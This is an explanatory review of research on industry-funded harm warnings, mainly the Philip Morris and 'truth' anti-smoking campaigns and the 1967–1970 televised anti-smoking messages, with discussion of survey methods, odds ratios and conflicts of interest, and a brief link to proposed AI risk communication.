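# Effectiveness of industry-funded harm warnings in tobacco, gambling and alcohol, and what it implies for AI

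## What counts as an industry-funded warning, and how its effect is measured

Tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies have paid for messages about the harm their products do, sometimes by choice and sometimes because a law, court or settlement required it. Researchers have studied these warnings for decades, mostly to find out whether they reduce harm and whether it matters who writes them.

In 2000, American teenagers could see two large campaigns against smoking on national television. Philip Morris, the cigarette maker, had launched "Think. Don't Smoke" in 1998 with a budget of more than $100 million a year. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) describes its advertisements as showing role-model teenagers who gave their reasons for not smoking, such as "my mind" and "my body". The American Legacy Foundation,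 a non-profit organisation, launched "truth" in February 2000 with advertisements that attacked the tobacco companies. In one, young people unload body bags outside a tobacco company's offices while a teenager with a megaphone asks the executives whether they know how many people tobacco kills every day. The foundation's money came from a 1998 settlement that required cigarette makers, including Philip Morris, to pay 46 US states, so Philip Morris was helping to pay for both campaigns.

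The two campaigns also differed in content. A harm warning, strictly, tells users or the public about damage the product can do, as a cancer label on a cigarette pack does. *Getting to the Truth* (Farrelly, Davis and Yarsevich, 2002), published by the foundation that ran "truth", reports that "Think. Don't Smoke" left out addiction and the long-term effects on health. "truth" gave the number of deaths and also attacked the companies' conduct, which makes it counter-marketing as well as a warning. A responsibility message such as "drink responsibly" names no harm. Studies of "prevention" or "education" often cover several of these kinds of message, and a result for one is weak evidence about another.

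### Who pays and who controls the message

Objections to industry money tend to confuse whether a company pays voluntarily with who has message control, meaning the power to decide what a campaign says, where it appears and how it is evaluated. A company can pay voluntarily and give someone else control, or be legally required to pay but still write the message itself.

| | The company controls the message | An outside body controls the message |
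|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary payment** | "Think. Don't Smoke" (tobacco): Philip Morris paid for it and ran it | GambleAware (gambling): British gambling companies donated, and a charity ran the campaigns |
| **Compelled payment** | Britain's gambling licence code: operators must tell customers how to gamble responsibly, in material they produce themselves | "truth" (tobacco): settlement money paid for it, and a foundation ran it |

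Real arrangements fit these categories loosely. British gambling donations were voluntary, but they were made under the threat of a statutory levy, a compulsory charge with a stated purpose. GambleAware (2026) recounts that after a regulator's review, the parties agreed to separate raising money from distributing it, "pending any statutory levy". The levy was eventually introduced, and the Gambling Commission's *Statutory Gambling Levy* (2025) tells licensed operators how to calculate it. GambleAware then announced that it would close by 31 March 2026.

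Compelled payment with outside control also takes more than one form. The settlement money went to a foundation, which made its own advertisements. *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* recounts a separate case, in which a federal judge ruled in 2006 that tobacco companies had to publish corrective statements on five subjects, including the addictiveness of nicotine and the harm of second-hand smoke. Starting in November 2017, after years of appeals, the companies themselves bought television time and newspaper space to deliver a message that was not their own.

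Industry-funded charities are the hardest to classify. Alcohol researchers call them social aspects organisations, and *Alcohol industry corporate social responsibility initiatives and harmful drinking* (Mialon and McCambridge, 2018) describes them as bodies that alcohol companies set up together to carry out their social responsibility work. The Dutch industry had one by 1984, and by 2013 there were more than 40 worldwide. Such a body may be legally separate from its donors but still depend on them for next year's budget. Whether it belongs in the right-hand column depends on who appoints its board, who approves its campaigns and what happens to its income if it offends its donors.

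The table also shows a weakness in comparing the two American campaigns. One had voluntary funding and company control, while the other had compelled funding and outside control, so even a perfect comparison could not establish whether compulsion or control made the difference. The advertisements also differed in content, which alone might explain any difference in results. Separating these explanations requires cases with the other two combinations of funding and control, or experiments in which people see identical words under different sponsors' names.

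There are now proposals that AI companies pay for public communication about the risks of their products. Anyone drafting such a scheme has to decide who must pay and who writes the message, and can draw on a long record of different choices in tobacco, gambling and alcohol.

### From noticing a message to avoiding harm

For a warning to make illness, debt or death less likely, someone must notice it, take it in, learn or come to believe something, form an intention, and act on that intention. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015) sorts the outcomes of experiments into a sequence like this: attention and memory, emotional and mental reactions, attitudes and beliefs, intentions, and behaviour. *Nature and Potential Impact of Alcohol Health Warning Labels*, a review of research on bottle labels, sorts its studies in a similar way.

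The message can get stuck at any step. Wogalter and colleagues call this a bottleneck in their model of warnings, which *Eye movements and brain oscillations to symbolic safety signs with different comprehensibility* applies to safety signs. In an invented example, 60 of 100 drinkers notice a label, 30 of them learn something new from it, 6 decide to drink less and 2 do. A researcher could truthfully report that the label reached 60% of drinkers or that it changed the behaviour of 2%.

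A warning's effect can be lost at different points for different reasons. A smoker may already know that smoking causes cancer, so reading it again adds nothing. Because of addiction, many people who sincerely plan to quit do not manage it. Behaviour can also change without reducing harm. A gambler who closes an account with one bookmaker may open another elsewhere. If a small group of heavy drinkers suffers most of the damage, a warning that persuades light drinkers to skip a glass will lower average consumption without preventing most of the damage. Some effects also occur outside the chain. Noar and colleagues point out that a warning in public view may start conversations, which can influence people who never read it.

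Researchers often measure how effective people think a warning is and whether the public supports it, but neither is a link in the chain through which a warning works. Asking people how effective a warning seems is cheap and helps researchers choose between drafts, but Noar and colleagues knew of no evidence that a message must seem effective in order to work. People may support a label because it requires nothing of them.

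The last step matters most, but researchers can observe it least often. Lung cancer develops over many years, at a pace that varies from smoker to smoker, so Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, suggest measuring an intermediate outcome such as the share of people who smoke. This is a reasonable substitute for tobacco because the link between smoking and disease is among the best established in medicine. Intermediate outcomes work less well for gambling, because the same number of bets can be trivial for one household and ruinous for another.

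### Finding out who saw the message

To compare people who saw a campaign with people who did not, researchers must first tell them apart. Most surveys rely on recall, a person's own report of having seen the campaign, and their questions vary widely in strictness. Researchers measure unaided recall by asking people, without prompting, which messages they have seen lately, and aided recall by naming the topic or slogan and asking whether people have come across it. Farrelly and colleagues used a stricter measure, confirmed awareness. Their interviewers described only the opening of an advertisement, such as young people unloading large white bags onto a pavement in the "truth" campaign, and then asked what happened next. Teenagers who could not say were not counted as having seen it. Online surveys now make a simpler check possible. *The Validity of Impressions as a Media Dose Metric* describes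 one in California that played each advertisement and asked people whether they had seen it before.

All of these methods are subject to selective recall, the tendency to notice and remember messages that fit what one already thinks or does. A teenager who has decided against smoking may remember an advertisement that a smoker ignored. A survey would then find less smoking among those who recalled the campaign, even if the campaign had changed nobody's mind. Conversely, teenagers who are curious about cigarettes may pay more attention to anything on the subject, which would make a harmless campaign look as though it had encouraged smoking.

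Surveying the same people more than once helps because researchers can start with teenagers who have no plans to smoke and see which of them later develop such plans. Davis and colleagues did this, but only 47% of the 34,740 students who answered their first questionnaire completed all three, and students who smoked were among those more likely to drop out. The researchers gave extra weight to students who stayed but resembled those who left, a standard adjustment that can correct only for differences the questionnaire recorded. They also relied on students' own reports of their smoking.

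Researchers can also measure exposure from broadcasting records, which don't depend on memory. Rating points measure how much of an audience an advertisement could have reached in a given television market, and *Effect of a Statewide Media Campaign on Smoking Cessation Among Florida Adults* calls them the most rigorous measure of exposure when there is no control group. But markets differ in other ways too. Davis and colleagues give the example of a campaign that reaches rural areas less often than cities. Because rural people smoke more to begin with, places with more advertising would have less smoking even if the advertising had no effect. Epidemiologists call a third factor like rural residence, which is linked to both advertising and smoking, a confounder.

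### Experiments and changes in the law

Randomisation is the best protection against confounders. The researcher randomly assigns some participants to see the warning and the rest to see something else or nothing. With enough participants, the two groups will be alike on average in age, income, prior smoking and everything else, including things nobody measured. A later difference between them therefore comes from the warning or from chance, and statistical tests can estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large.

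Experiments are less realistic than everyday exposure to warnings. Noar and colleagues estimate that a pack-a-day smoker may see the pack 7,300 times a year, far more often than any laboratory participant sees a warning. Participants may also look at a warning only because a researcher has put it in front of them, when they would have skipped it in a shop or an app. Many experiments end within an hour, so they measure beliefs and intentions far more often than behaviour.

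A national law usually reaches everyone at once, so researchers can't randomise who is exposed to it. *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option* (Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues, 2015) recommends the interrupted time series as the "next best" design for such cases. This design needs many measurements of the same outcome, such as monthly cigarette sales, before and after a change on a known date. Researchers estimate the trend before the change, extend it to forecast what would have happened without the change, and compare the forecast with what did happen. The effect may appear as a sudden drop, a steeper decline, or both.

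The method improves on a simple before-and-after comparison because it accounts for the earlier trend. If sales were already falling by 2% a year and kept falling at that rate after a new label appeared, they would be lower afterwards, but not because of the label. The main risk is that something else affects sales at about the same time, such as a tax rise in the month the labels arrive. Comparing the results with those from an area that had the tax rise but not the labels removes much of this problem. Lopez Bernal and colleagues add that researchers should decide in advance what shape of change they expect, and after what delay, because trying every possible shape on the finished data is likely to turn up one that fits by chance.

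### Reading an odds ratio

Many of these studies report their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a risk of 25% means odds of 25 to 75, or 0.33. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, and a value of 1 means no difference. If the outcome is smoking, an odds ratio above 1 for people who saw a warning means they were more likely to smoke than people who did not see it. If the study's design rules out other explanations, the warning backfired.

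*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) discusses a drug trial in which 25% of the untreated men and 20% of the treated men developed prostate cancer. The risk fell by five percentage points, or a fifth. The odds were 0.33 and 0.25, which gives an odds ratio of about 0.75, and this is easily misread as a 25% fall in risk.

To get from an odds ratio back to percentage points, one needs the risk in the comparison group. If that risk is *p* and the odds ratio is *OR*, then

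risk in the other group = (*OR* × *p*) ÷ (1 − *p* + *OR* × *p*)

With *p* = 0.25 and *OR* = 0.75, the formula gives 0.20, as it should. With *p* = 0.02, the same odds ratio gives 0.015, a fall of half a percentage point. Readers therefore can't judge the practical size of an effect from an odds ratio without knowing the comparison group's risk. The conversion is only approximate when researchers have adjusted the ratio for factors such as age and sex, as most surveys do.

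The gap between odds and risk grows as the outcome becomes more common. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* cites an experiment on drug labels in which 11 of 14 doctors made a dosing error with one label and 3 of 14 with another. The odds ratio was 13.4, although the first group was only 3.7 times as likely to make an error. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, roughly the range of values consistent with the data, was wide (2.2 to 81.7) because the study had only 28 participants.

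## Surveys of teenagers who saw anti-smoking advertisements

Philip Morris's and the American Legacy Foundation's advertisements suited different groups of teenagers. In one of Philip Morris's "Think. Don't Smoke" advertisements, a girl turns down a cigarette and goes on to earn a black belt in karate, and in others athletes refuse to smoke, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Philip Morris campaign against teen smoking backfires, study finds*. Davis and colleagues describe the campaign as targeted at low-risk teenagers, because the young people in the advertisements had already decided not to smoke. Howard Willard, the Philip Morris executive in charge of preventing youth smoking, defended the content, telling reporters that the company's research supported emphasising immediate problems, such as poor endurance, over long-term disease.

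The foundation aimed its campaign at teenagers who were tempted to smoke. Farrelly and colleagues explain that its staff assumed young people start smoking because a cigarette stands for independence, risk and rebellion, so they tried to offer a rival identity. They sold "truth" as a brand, like Nike or Sprite, with T-shirts, stickers and a website, and cast "edgy" teenagers who might plausibly have smoked. In "Body Bags", the advertisement with the megaphone, the teenagers deliver 1,200 bags, one for each person tobacco killed in a day. According to Newswise's *Youth smoking prevention campaign increases accuracy of teens peer smoking perceptions*, the "truth" advertisements gave young people facts and avoided telling them not to smoke.

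Both campaigns got noticed. Late in 2000, 75% of 12- to 17-year-olds could describe at least one "truth" advertisement, and 66% could describe one from Philip Morris. Teenagers who had ruled out smoking, teenagers open to it and regular smokers were about equally receptive to "truth", whereas smokers and those open to smoking were less receptive to the Philip Morris advertisements. Even so, 70% to 80% of young people in the foundation's surveys thought the Philip Morris spots would probably or definitely make a friend decide not to smoke, as California Healthline's *Philip Morris Anti-Smoking Ads Do Not Work, Could Undermine Other Prevention Efforts* reported. A researcher who had asked only how persuasive the advertisements seemed would have called the company's campaign a success. (Not every audience liked it. Chinese adolescents interviewed for *What types of tobacco control public service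 advertisements work for Chinese adolescents?* ranked a "Think. Don't Smoke" advertisement among the least effective, and disliked its romance and humour.)

### Two telephone surveys, before and during "truth"

The foundation paid for two national telephone surveys of people aged 12 to 17. The first ran from December 1999 to early February 2000, just before "truth" began, and included 3,439 people. The second ran from September to December 2000, up to ten months into the campaign, and included 6,233. The response rate was about 52% in both.

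Farrelly and colleagues published an analysis of the answers in the *American Journal of Public Health* in June 2002. Between the two surveys, agreement with the beliefs that "truth" promoted rose by between 6.6% and 26.4%. The largest shifts were in the belief that tobacco companies lie about health risks and in the wish to join efforts against smoking. Teenagers who had seen more of the campaign held these views more strongly. After adjusting for other differences between the teenagers, the researchers found that exposure to "truth" was associated with stronger anti-tobacco attitudes on all but one of the measures. Exposure to the Philip Morris advertisements was not associated with stronger attitudes on most measures, and it was associated with lower odds of believing that cigarette companies lie about the harm to smokers.

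Teenagers who had seen "truth" advertisements were slightly less likely to intend to smoke in the next year, though this result was only marginally significant. Those who had seen "Think. Don't Smoke" were more likely to intend to. California Healthline reported this as a change in the odds that a teenager "will begin smoking", but the finding was about teenagers' intentions.

The design is also much better for evaluating "truth" than "Think. Don't Smoke". The first survey took place before "truth" launched, but after "Think. Don't Smoke" went on the air in 1998. The finding against "Think. Don't Smoke" rests on a comparison between teenagers who remembered it and teenagers who did not.

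*Sustaining 'truth'* (Farrelly, Davis and colleagues, 2009) extended the series to eight surveys and 35,074 teenagers over the first three years of the "truth" campaign. Recall of "truth" was again associated with steady movement in attitudes, beliefs and intentions against smoking. Recall of the Philip Morris campaign was associated with more favourable views of the tobacco industry. Each survey questioned a new sample, so the researchers still could not track changes in individual teenagers.

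### Following the same pupils for three years

Davis and colleagues surveyed pupils in grades 6 to 12 by questionnaire at 83 schools, in seven communities across five states, between 2000 and 2002. Their analysis covers the 16,327 pupils who completed all three rounds, just under half of those who began. In the second and third rounds, pupils reported how often they had seen the "truth" and "Think. Don't Smoke" campaigns in the past year. Those who answered "often" or "very often" both times counted as having high recall of a campaign, and those who answered "rarely" or less often both times counted as having low recall. About 31% had high recall of "truth", compared with fewer than 7% for "Think. Don't Smoke".

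The table covers pupils who did not smoke, or did not intend to, at the start. It gives odds ratios for high recall compared with low recall, with 95% confidence intervals.

| At the third survey, the pupil... | High recall of "truth" | High recall of "Think. Don't Smoke" |
|---|---|---|
| expects to try a cigarette soon | 0.48 (0.32–0.70) | 1.76 (1.10–2.83) |
| expects to smoke within a year | 0.85 (0.69–1.05) | 1.02 (0.77–1.35) |
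| expects to be smoking in five years | 0.62 (0.48–0.81) | 1.13 (0.75–1.68) |
| would accept a cigarette from a best friend | 0.85 (0.70–1.03) | 1.09 (0.82–1.45) |
| has made no firm decision against smoking | 0.78 (0.62–0.99) | 1.19 (0.90–1.59) |
| smoked in the past 30 days | 0.75 (0.63–0.88) | 1.19 (0.88–1.63) |
| smoked on at least 20 of the past 30 days | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) | 1.07 (0.71–1.62) |

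About 17% of the pupils who did not smoke at the start had smoked in the past month by the end. If that was the rate among pupils with low recall of "truth", the rate among pupils with high recall would be about 13%, given the odds ratio of 0.75. That would be a large effect for a television campaign. Pupils with medium recall were about as likely to have smoked as those with low recall (odds ratio 0.99). This could mean that the campaign only works on pupils who see a lot of it, or that pupils who remember a lot of it differ in some other way.

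For the Philip Morris campaign, one result out of seven is statistically significant, a ratio of 1.76 for coming to expect to try a cigarette soon. Only 4.1% of pupils came to expect this, so the ratio means a rise from about 4% to about 7%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since pupils with medium recall show a similar increase (1.47, with an interval of 1.21 to 1.78). Oddly, the campaign had no measurable association with expecting to smoke within a year, though a teenager whom an advertisement had nudged towards a cigarette "soon" ought to expect one within a year as well. Davis and colleagues call their result consistent with the 2002 finding, but that finding was about smoking in the next year, for which their own estimate is 1.02.

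"Think. Don't Smoke" also seems to have done some good among pupils at low risk of smoking. Davis and colleagues split the sample into 6,466 high-risk pupils, who had tried smoking or were open to it, and 7,306 low-risk pupils, who had not tried it and were not open to it. Low-risk pupils with high recall of the campaign were more likely to disapprove of smoking by people their age (odds ratio 1.41), to see not smoking as a way to express independence (1.40) and to believe that smoking kills one in three of those who start by 18 (1.41). High-risk pupils with high recall showed no change on any of the seven beliefs in the questionnaire. The "truth" campaign shifted beliefs in both groups, most strongly the belief that smoking a pack a day is harmful (odds ratios of about 2.5).

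The questionnaire also asked whether cigarette companies try to get young people to start smoking. Recall of the Philip Morris campaign made no difference to the answers in either group (odds ratios between 0.97 and 1.01). This is only one question about the companies, but it is a reason to be a little cautious about the finding in *Sustaining 'truth'* that the campaign improved the industry's image.

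The data were collected for an experiment. Researchers matched communities, nearly all of which had received little "truth" advertising, and randomly chose which would get more. In two of the communities, the volume rose to between 100% and 120% of the national average. The extra advertising aired as planned, but pupils in those communities were only modestly more aware of the campaign than pupils elsewhere, and there were no significant differences between communities in beliefs, intentions or smoking. Davis and colleagues then used differences in recall between individual pupils to calculate the odds ratios in the table.

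The null result is weak evidence that "truth" failed, because seven communities are too few to detect anything but a large effect, and an advertisement that pupils barely notice cannot be expected to change them. But it means that all the favourable results come from non-randomised comparisons. The study also found only a weak correlation between how much "truth" advertising a community received and how much of it pupils remembered, although Davis and colleagues point to national data showing a strong correlation.

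### How many first cigarettes "truth" prevented

The best-known estimates for "truth" measure exposure in rating points, not by what teenagers remember seeing. One hundred points correspond to an average of one viewing per person. Farrelly, Davis and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence of a dose-response relationship between 'truth' antismoking ads and youth smoking*, combined ratings for the 210 US media markets with an annual school survey of roughly 50,000 pupils. According to the summary in CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database that rates prevention programmes, smoking in grades 8, 10 and 12 fell by 7.3 percentage points between 1999 and 2002, to 18.0%, and the researchers' model estimated that without the campaign it would have fallen by 5.7 points, to 19.6%. They therefore credited "truth" with about 22% of the decline, or some 300,000 fewer young smokers.

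Smoking was falling by 3.2% a year before the campaign and by 6.8% a year afterwards. The decline was greater in markets where more of the "truth" advertising had run, after the researchers adjusted for cigarette prices, state spending on tobacco control, and the income and education of each market.

*The influence of the national truth® campaign on smoking initiation* (Farrelly, Nonnemaker and colleagues, 2009) used a national survey that interviewed 8,904 adolescents every year from 1997 to 2004. Each additional 10,000 rating points, about 100 viewings per person, was associated with a 20% lower risk of starting to smoke. Among 20-year-olds who had never smoked, for example, 6.8% started, compared with the 8.5% that the model estimated would have started without the campaign. Adding up such differences over all ages from 2000 to 2004 gave an estimated 456,281 people whom the campaign kept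 from starting, which is the figure campaigners quote most.

Repetition has made that number sound more certain. *Cost and Threshold Analysis of the FinishIt Campaign to Prevent Youth Smoking* states that "truth" prevented more than 450,000 young people from smoking. But the survey asked when people had smoked their first cigarette, and many people who try one never become regular smokers. The estimate also depends on how well the model predicts smoking without the campaign, which nobody observed. The reviewers for CrimeSolutions rated "truth" as "promising" but advised caution, because researchers cannot fully separate the effects of a national campaign from those of school programmes and local laws introduced in the same years.

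Events after 2002 show that much besides the "truth" campaign was reducing teenage smoking. By 2013 only 9% of Americans aged 12 to 17 smoked, down from 23% when the campaign began, even though its funding had fallen by 2009 to less than half of its 2001 peak. The 22% estimate means only that the campaign sped up a decline that would have happened anyway.

The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates tobacco, later ran a national youth campaign called "The Real Cost". *Cost-Effectiveness of Using Mass Media to Prevent Tobacco Use among Youth* reports that evaluators found the campaign cost-effective, with a positive return on investment, and that a 2015 review found the same of all ten anti-tobacco campaigns it covered, in five countries, on cost-effectiveness. To calculate a return, economists must first estimate how many people the campaign kept from smoking, so the result can be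 no more reliable than that estimate. For a national campaign, the estimate usually comes from comparing places or viewers, as the "truth" researchers did. Cost-effectiveness is also an easier test than it may appear, because smoking causes so much illness and early death that a campaign can pay for itself by changing the behaviour of a very small share of its audience.

### Whether the effect lasts

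Colston, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking*, tested whether advertising in the final year of school affected smoking one or two years later. For pupils surveyed between 2001 and 2015, they added up the "truth" and state-sponsored advertising that had run in each pupil's television market over the previous 12 months. Among 7,502 who had never smoked, 4.5% had smoked in the past month at follow-up. Among 11,998 who had not smoked daily, 4.9% had become daily smokers. Neither rate varied with the amount of advertising in the main analysis. In one supplementary analysis, which left out people with missing answers, the quarter of the sample with the most advertising were more likely to have started smoking (risk ratio 1.43, interval 1.01 to 2.03).

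Colston and colleagues suggest that the campaigns worked in the short term and then wore off, but their data also fit other explanations. They counted only advertising from the 12 months before the final-year survey, so they could not tell whether 14-year-olds whom "truth" had deterred from smoking took it up later. They measured whether advertising seen at 18 protects people as they leave school, when most leave home and many begin to take new risks, but the advertisements were written for younger teenagers. They also pooled "truth" with state campaigns and used ratings for broadcast television, which capture less and less of what teenagers watch.

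They note that studies that follow the same people and ask them what they remember tend to find lasting effects, while studies based on audience ratings tend not to. Farrelly and Nonnemaker's study is an exception, since it used ratings and followed the same people for years. Ratings may be too crude to detect lasting effects, because they assign one figure to everybody in a market. It is equally possible that relying on people's memories makes the advertisements look more effective than they were.

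### Advertisements aimed at parents

Philip Morris stopped showing "Think. Don't Smoke" on television in 2002. In *Philip Morris' Termination of Ineffective 'Anti-Smoking' Ads Is Positive Step*, Myers (2002) welcomed the decision on behalf of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. Philip Morris kept a second campaign, "Talk. They'll Listen", which urged parents to discuss smoking with their children.

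Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues (2006) evaluated both sorts of message in *Effect of televised, tobacco company-funded smoking prevention advertising*. They used television ratings to estimate how many company advertisements the average teenager had seen in each of 75 markets, and combined these estimates with school surveys of 103,172 pupils in grades 8, 10 and 12 from 1999 to 2002. They adjusted for individual and geographic differences, tobacco policy and other anti-tobacco advertising.

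Advertisements aimed at teenagers had little relation to anything the researchers measured. But among pupils in grades 10 and 12, each additional time a pupil had seen an advertisement aimed at parents, over the four months before the survey, was associated with lower perceived harm from smoking (odds ratio 0.93), stronger approval of smoking (1.11), stronger intentions to smoke (1.12) and a greater likelihood of having smoked in the past 30 days (1.12, confidence interval 1.04 to 1.19).

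Converting the last figure, an odds ratio of 1.12, into percentage points requires a baseline. In a 2001 government survey, 28.5% of American high-school pupils had smoked in the previous month. From that baseline, the odds ratio gives 30.9%, an increase of 2.4 points. The ends of the interval give increases of 0.8 and 3.7 points.

Cheryl Olson, a consultant to Philip Morris on smoking prevention, criticized the study in *An Insider's View of Philip Morris' Anti-Smoking Campaign*, a post on a social marketing blog. She pointed out that teenagers had seen an average of 1.13 of the parent advertisements in four months, or about half a minute out of roughly 366 hours of television, and doubted that so little exposure could change their behaviour. She also argued that with more than 100,000 pupils the researchers should have used 99% confidence intervals, because a very large sample can make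 trivial differences statistically significant.

The statistical complaint makes little difference. A 99% interval calculated from the published figures runs from roughly 1.02 to 1.22 for recent smoking, which still excludes 1. The sample also provides less evidence than its size suggests. Every pupil in a market at a given time has the same estimated exposure, so the researchers were in effect comparing 75 markets over a few years.

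Her point about the dose is much stronger, and the estimates for the "truth" campaign support it. Farrelly and Nonnemaker's team found that about 100 viewings of advertisements made for teenagers were associated with a 20% lower risk of starting to smoke, or about 0.2% per viewing. Wakefield and colleagues estimated that one viewing of an advertisement made for parents raised the odds of smoking by 12%. The outcomes and time periods differ, but a roughly fiftyfold gap is hard to believe. It seems more likely that the number of parent advertisements in a market reflected something else about that market or year that the adjustments missed.

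The evidence fits poorly with reactance, the urge to do the opposite of what one is told, which psychologists offer as a possible explanation for harm from company campaigns. Reactance should be strongest when an advertisement addresses the teenager directly, but Wakefield and colleagues found almost no effect from those advertisements. They concluded cautiously that the parent advertisements "may have harmful effects". Medical Xpress left out this uncertainty in its title, *Anti-smoking ads lead youths to smoke* (2006).

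### Memory, dropout and honesty

Selective recall is the biggest problem for the surveys that rely on memory. Davis and colleagues measured recall in the second and third rounds and smoking in the third, so exposure and outcome came partly from the same questionnaire. Pupils who had turned against smoking between rounds might have remembered the "truth" campaign better as a result. The researchers adjusted for whether pupils knew each slogan at the start, and found that smokers and non-smokers reported similar recall. Both checks help, but neither can rule out that a change in attitude improved pupils' memory of one campaign.

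An earlier survey in Massachusetts, which they took as a model, handled the timing better because it asked teenagers about the advertisements years before measuring the outcome. According to the National Academies, researchers followed 592 young people aged 12 to 15 from 1993 to 1997 to evaluate the state's own campaign. Those aged 12 or 13 who said at the outset that they had seen its television advertisements were about half as likely to become regular smokers (odds ratio 0.49). Later smoking could not have affected their recall, but teenagers already opposed to smoking may have paid more attention to the advertisements.

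The Davis study is stronger because the same pupils answered the same questions about two campaigns, and the results differed. A general habit of noticing anti-smoking messages, or of giving adults the answer they want, would have pushed both sets of results the same way. Bias alone could explain the difference only if it favoured one campaign over the other. This is possible, because "edgy" advertising and role models appeal to different teenagers, and the questionnaire may not have recorded how those teenagers differ.

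The effect of dropout is harder to judge. Besides smokers, pupils who lived with a smoker and pupils with low expectations at school were more likely to leave the study, and these are the teenagers for whom a prevention campaign matters most. The researchers' weighting assumes that pupils who left would have reacted to the advertisements like similar pupils who stayed. If the pupils who left were harder to persuade, the study overstates the effect of "truth" and could have missed harm from "Think. Don't Smoke".

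Self-report is a smaller problem. In a national school survey that tested pupils' saliva for cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, only 1.3% had under-reported their smoking, and under-reporting was unrelated to recall of "truth". Davis and colleagues cite this to defend their own paper questionnaires. However, Cheryl Healton and Lyndon Haviland, who helped write up the saliva tests, were the foundation's chief executive and chief operating officer in 2002.

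### The foundation as evaluator, and Philip Morris's reply

Healton and Haviland also wrote the 2002 article that found Philip Morris's campaign counterproductive, with Peter Messeri, whom the foundation listed as staff in a report that June, and three others, most of whom worked at RTI, the research institute that coordinated the foundation's evaluations. One of the Davis study's four authors was a foundation employee. Farrelly, of RTI, was an author of every favourable estimate for "truth" described above. The foundation was thus judging its own campaign against its main rival. Healton publicly demanded that Philip Morris take its advertisements off the air on the basis of a study she had co-written.

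None of this makes the results wrong. The researchers published an experiment that found no effect and evidence that "Think. Don't Smoke" benefited low-risk pupils, though neither result helped the foundation's case. Wakefield's team, which included no foundation staff, also found no benefit from the company's advertisements for teenagers, but it did not find that they did harm. The US Surgeon General's 2012 report, in a passage quoted by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, concluded that company programmes "have not demonstrated an impact" on whether young people start smoking. The campaign group's own claim that such programmes "even work to encourage kids to smoke" is stronger than the surveys of "Think. Don't Smoke" support.

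Philip Morris rejected the 2002 study. Carolyn Levy, who oversaw its anti-smoking advertising, said she had "serious questions" about how the foundation had carried it out. According to MediaPost's *Philip Morris Strikes Back Over Ad Criticism*, Willard said the company had interviewed more than 13,000 children and parents about its advertisements and aired only those in which at least 90% of the children could identify an anti-smoking message. It had spent over $300 million on youth smoking prevention since 1998 and aired 19 commercials. Smoking among high-school pupils had fallen from 36.4% to 28.5% in about five years, and Willard gave the advertisements as one of the causes.

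The testing shows that children understood the advertisements, but not that they smoked less. The foundation's surveys had already found that a large majority of teenagers called the spots persuasive while those most at risk were not persuaded. The national decline is no better evidence for the company's programme than for any other prevention programme running at the time. Farrelly's team had stronger evidence because it could compare places that had received more "truth" advertising with places that had received less. Wakefield and colleagues made the same comparison for the company's advertisements and found no benefit. After their article appeared, Philip Morris also dropped the television and radio part of "Talk. They'll Listen" under pressure from the foundation and other critics, according to MediaPost's *Philip Morris Yanks Teen Smoking Campaign*.

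## Smoking and drinking after warnings became compulsory

When a government or a court orders a warning, almost everyone who uses the product can see it from a known date. Researchers can then compare what people bought before and after that date, and rely less on what viewers remember. Governments and courts have imposed warnings on tobacco and alcohol since the 1960s, and in the best-known cases the companies did not choose the words. Different groups have paid for them. American broadcasters bore the cost of anti-smoking advertisements from 1967 to 1970, cigarette and drinks makers print the warnings on their own packaging, and the Canadian government funded a trial of bottle labels in Yukon.

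### Free airtime against smoking

In late 1966 a lawyer, John Banzhaf, asked the television station WCBS-TV for free airtime to answer its cigarette commercials. The station replied that its programmes already covered the health risks, and Banzhaf complained to the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American broadcasters. He relied on the Fairness Doctrine, a rule that stations airing one side of a controversial public question must also air the other. The commission agreed in June 1967 but refused him equal time. It told the station to provide, free and every week, "a significant amount of time for the other viewpoint", as quoted by the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy.

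The cost therefore fell on the broadcasters, who gave up airtime they could have sold, while cigarette makers paid nothing. In 1970 the three big networks aired 1,560 anti-smoking messages, worth about $75 million at market prices, about a third of the value of the cigarette commercials. The cigarette companies asked for the right to reply, but in 1971 a federal appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Butzner, upheld the commission's view that stations airing anti-smoking messages owed them no time.

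*Studying the Effects of Alcohol Advertising on Consumption*, a 1996 review, reports that all the studies that measured the effect of anti-smoking messages in this period found that they reduced smoking. James Hamilton's *The Demand for Cigarettes* (1972) estimated that the messages cut smoking by about 530 cigarettes per person per year, while cigarette advertising added about 95. Economists estimated that the teenage smoking rate was about three percentage points lower while the messages aired than just before.

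Hamilton's figure of 530 looks too high. According to US government statistics, sales fell by 290 cigarettes per adult, from about 4,280 in 1967 to about 3,990 in 1970. The messages could have prevented 530 only if smoking would otherwise have grown quickly, and sales had been almost flat for the previous two years. Other factors were also reducing smoking. The Surgeon General, the US government's chief public health officer, had published a report on smoking and health in 1964, and a 1965 law required a warning on every pack from January 1966, as the Cato Institute recounts.

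The events that followed are better evidence that the messages mattered. Congress banned cigarette commercials from radio and television starting in January 1971, and stations no longer had to give time to anti-smoking messages. These became ordinary public service announcements and aired much less often. Sales then rose to about 4,150 cigarettes per adult in 1973. *Cigarette Advertising and Public Policy* reports that Hamilton found no significant effect of the ban on total demand, and that Bishop and Yoo reached essentially the same conclusion with a more complex model. One explanation is that the ban removed an effective campaign against smoking along with the cigarette advertisements.

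Television also seems to have reached people whom earlier publicity had missed. *Fighting Tobacco Smoking* describes research on Americans who quit smoking between 1950 and 1980. The health scares of the 1950s, which spread mainly through newspapers and magazines, had relatively little influence on poorer groups. Those groups responded much more to the television messages of 1967 to 1970.

### The warning on American alcohol containers

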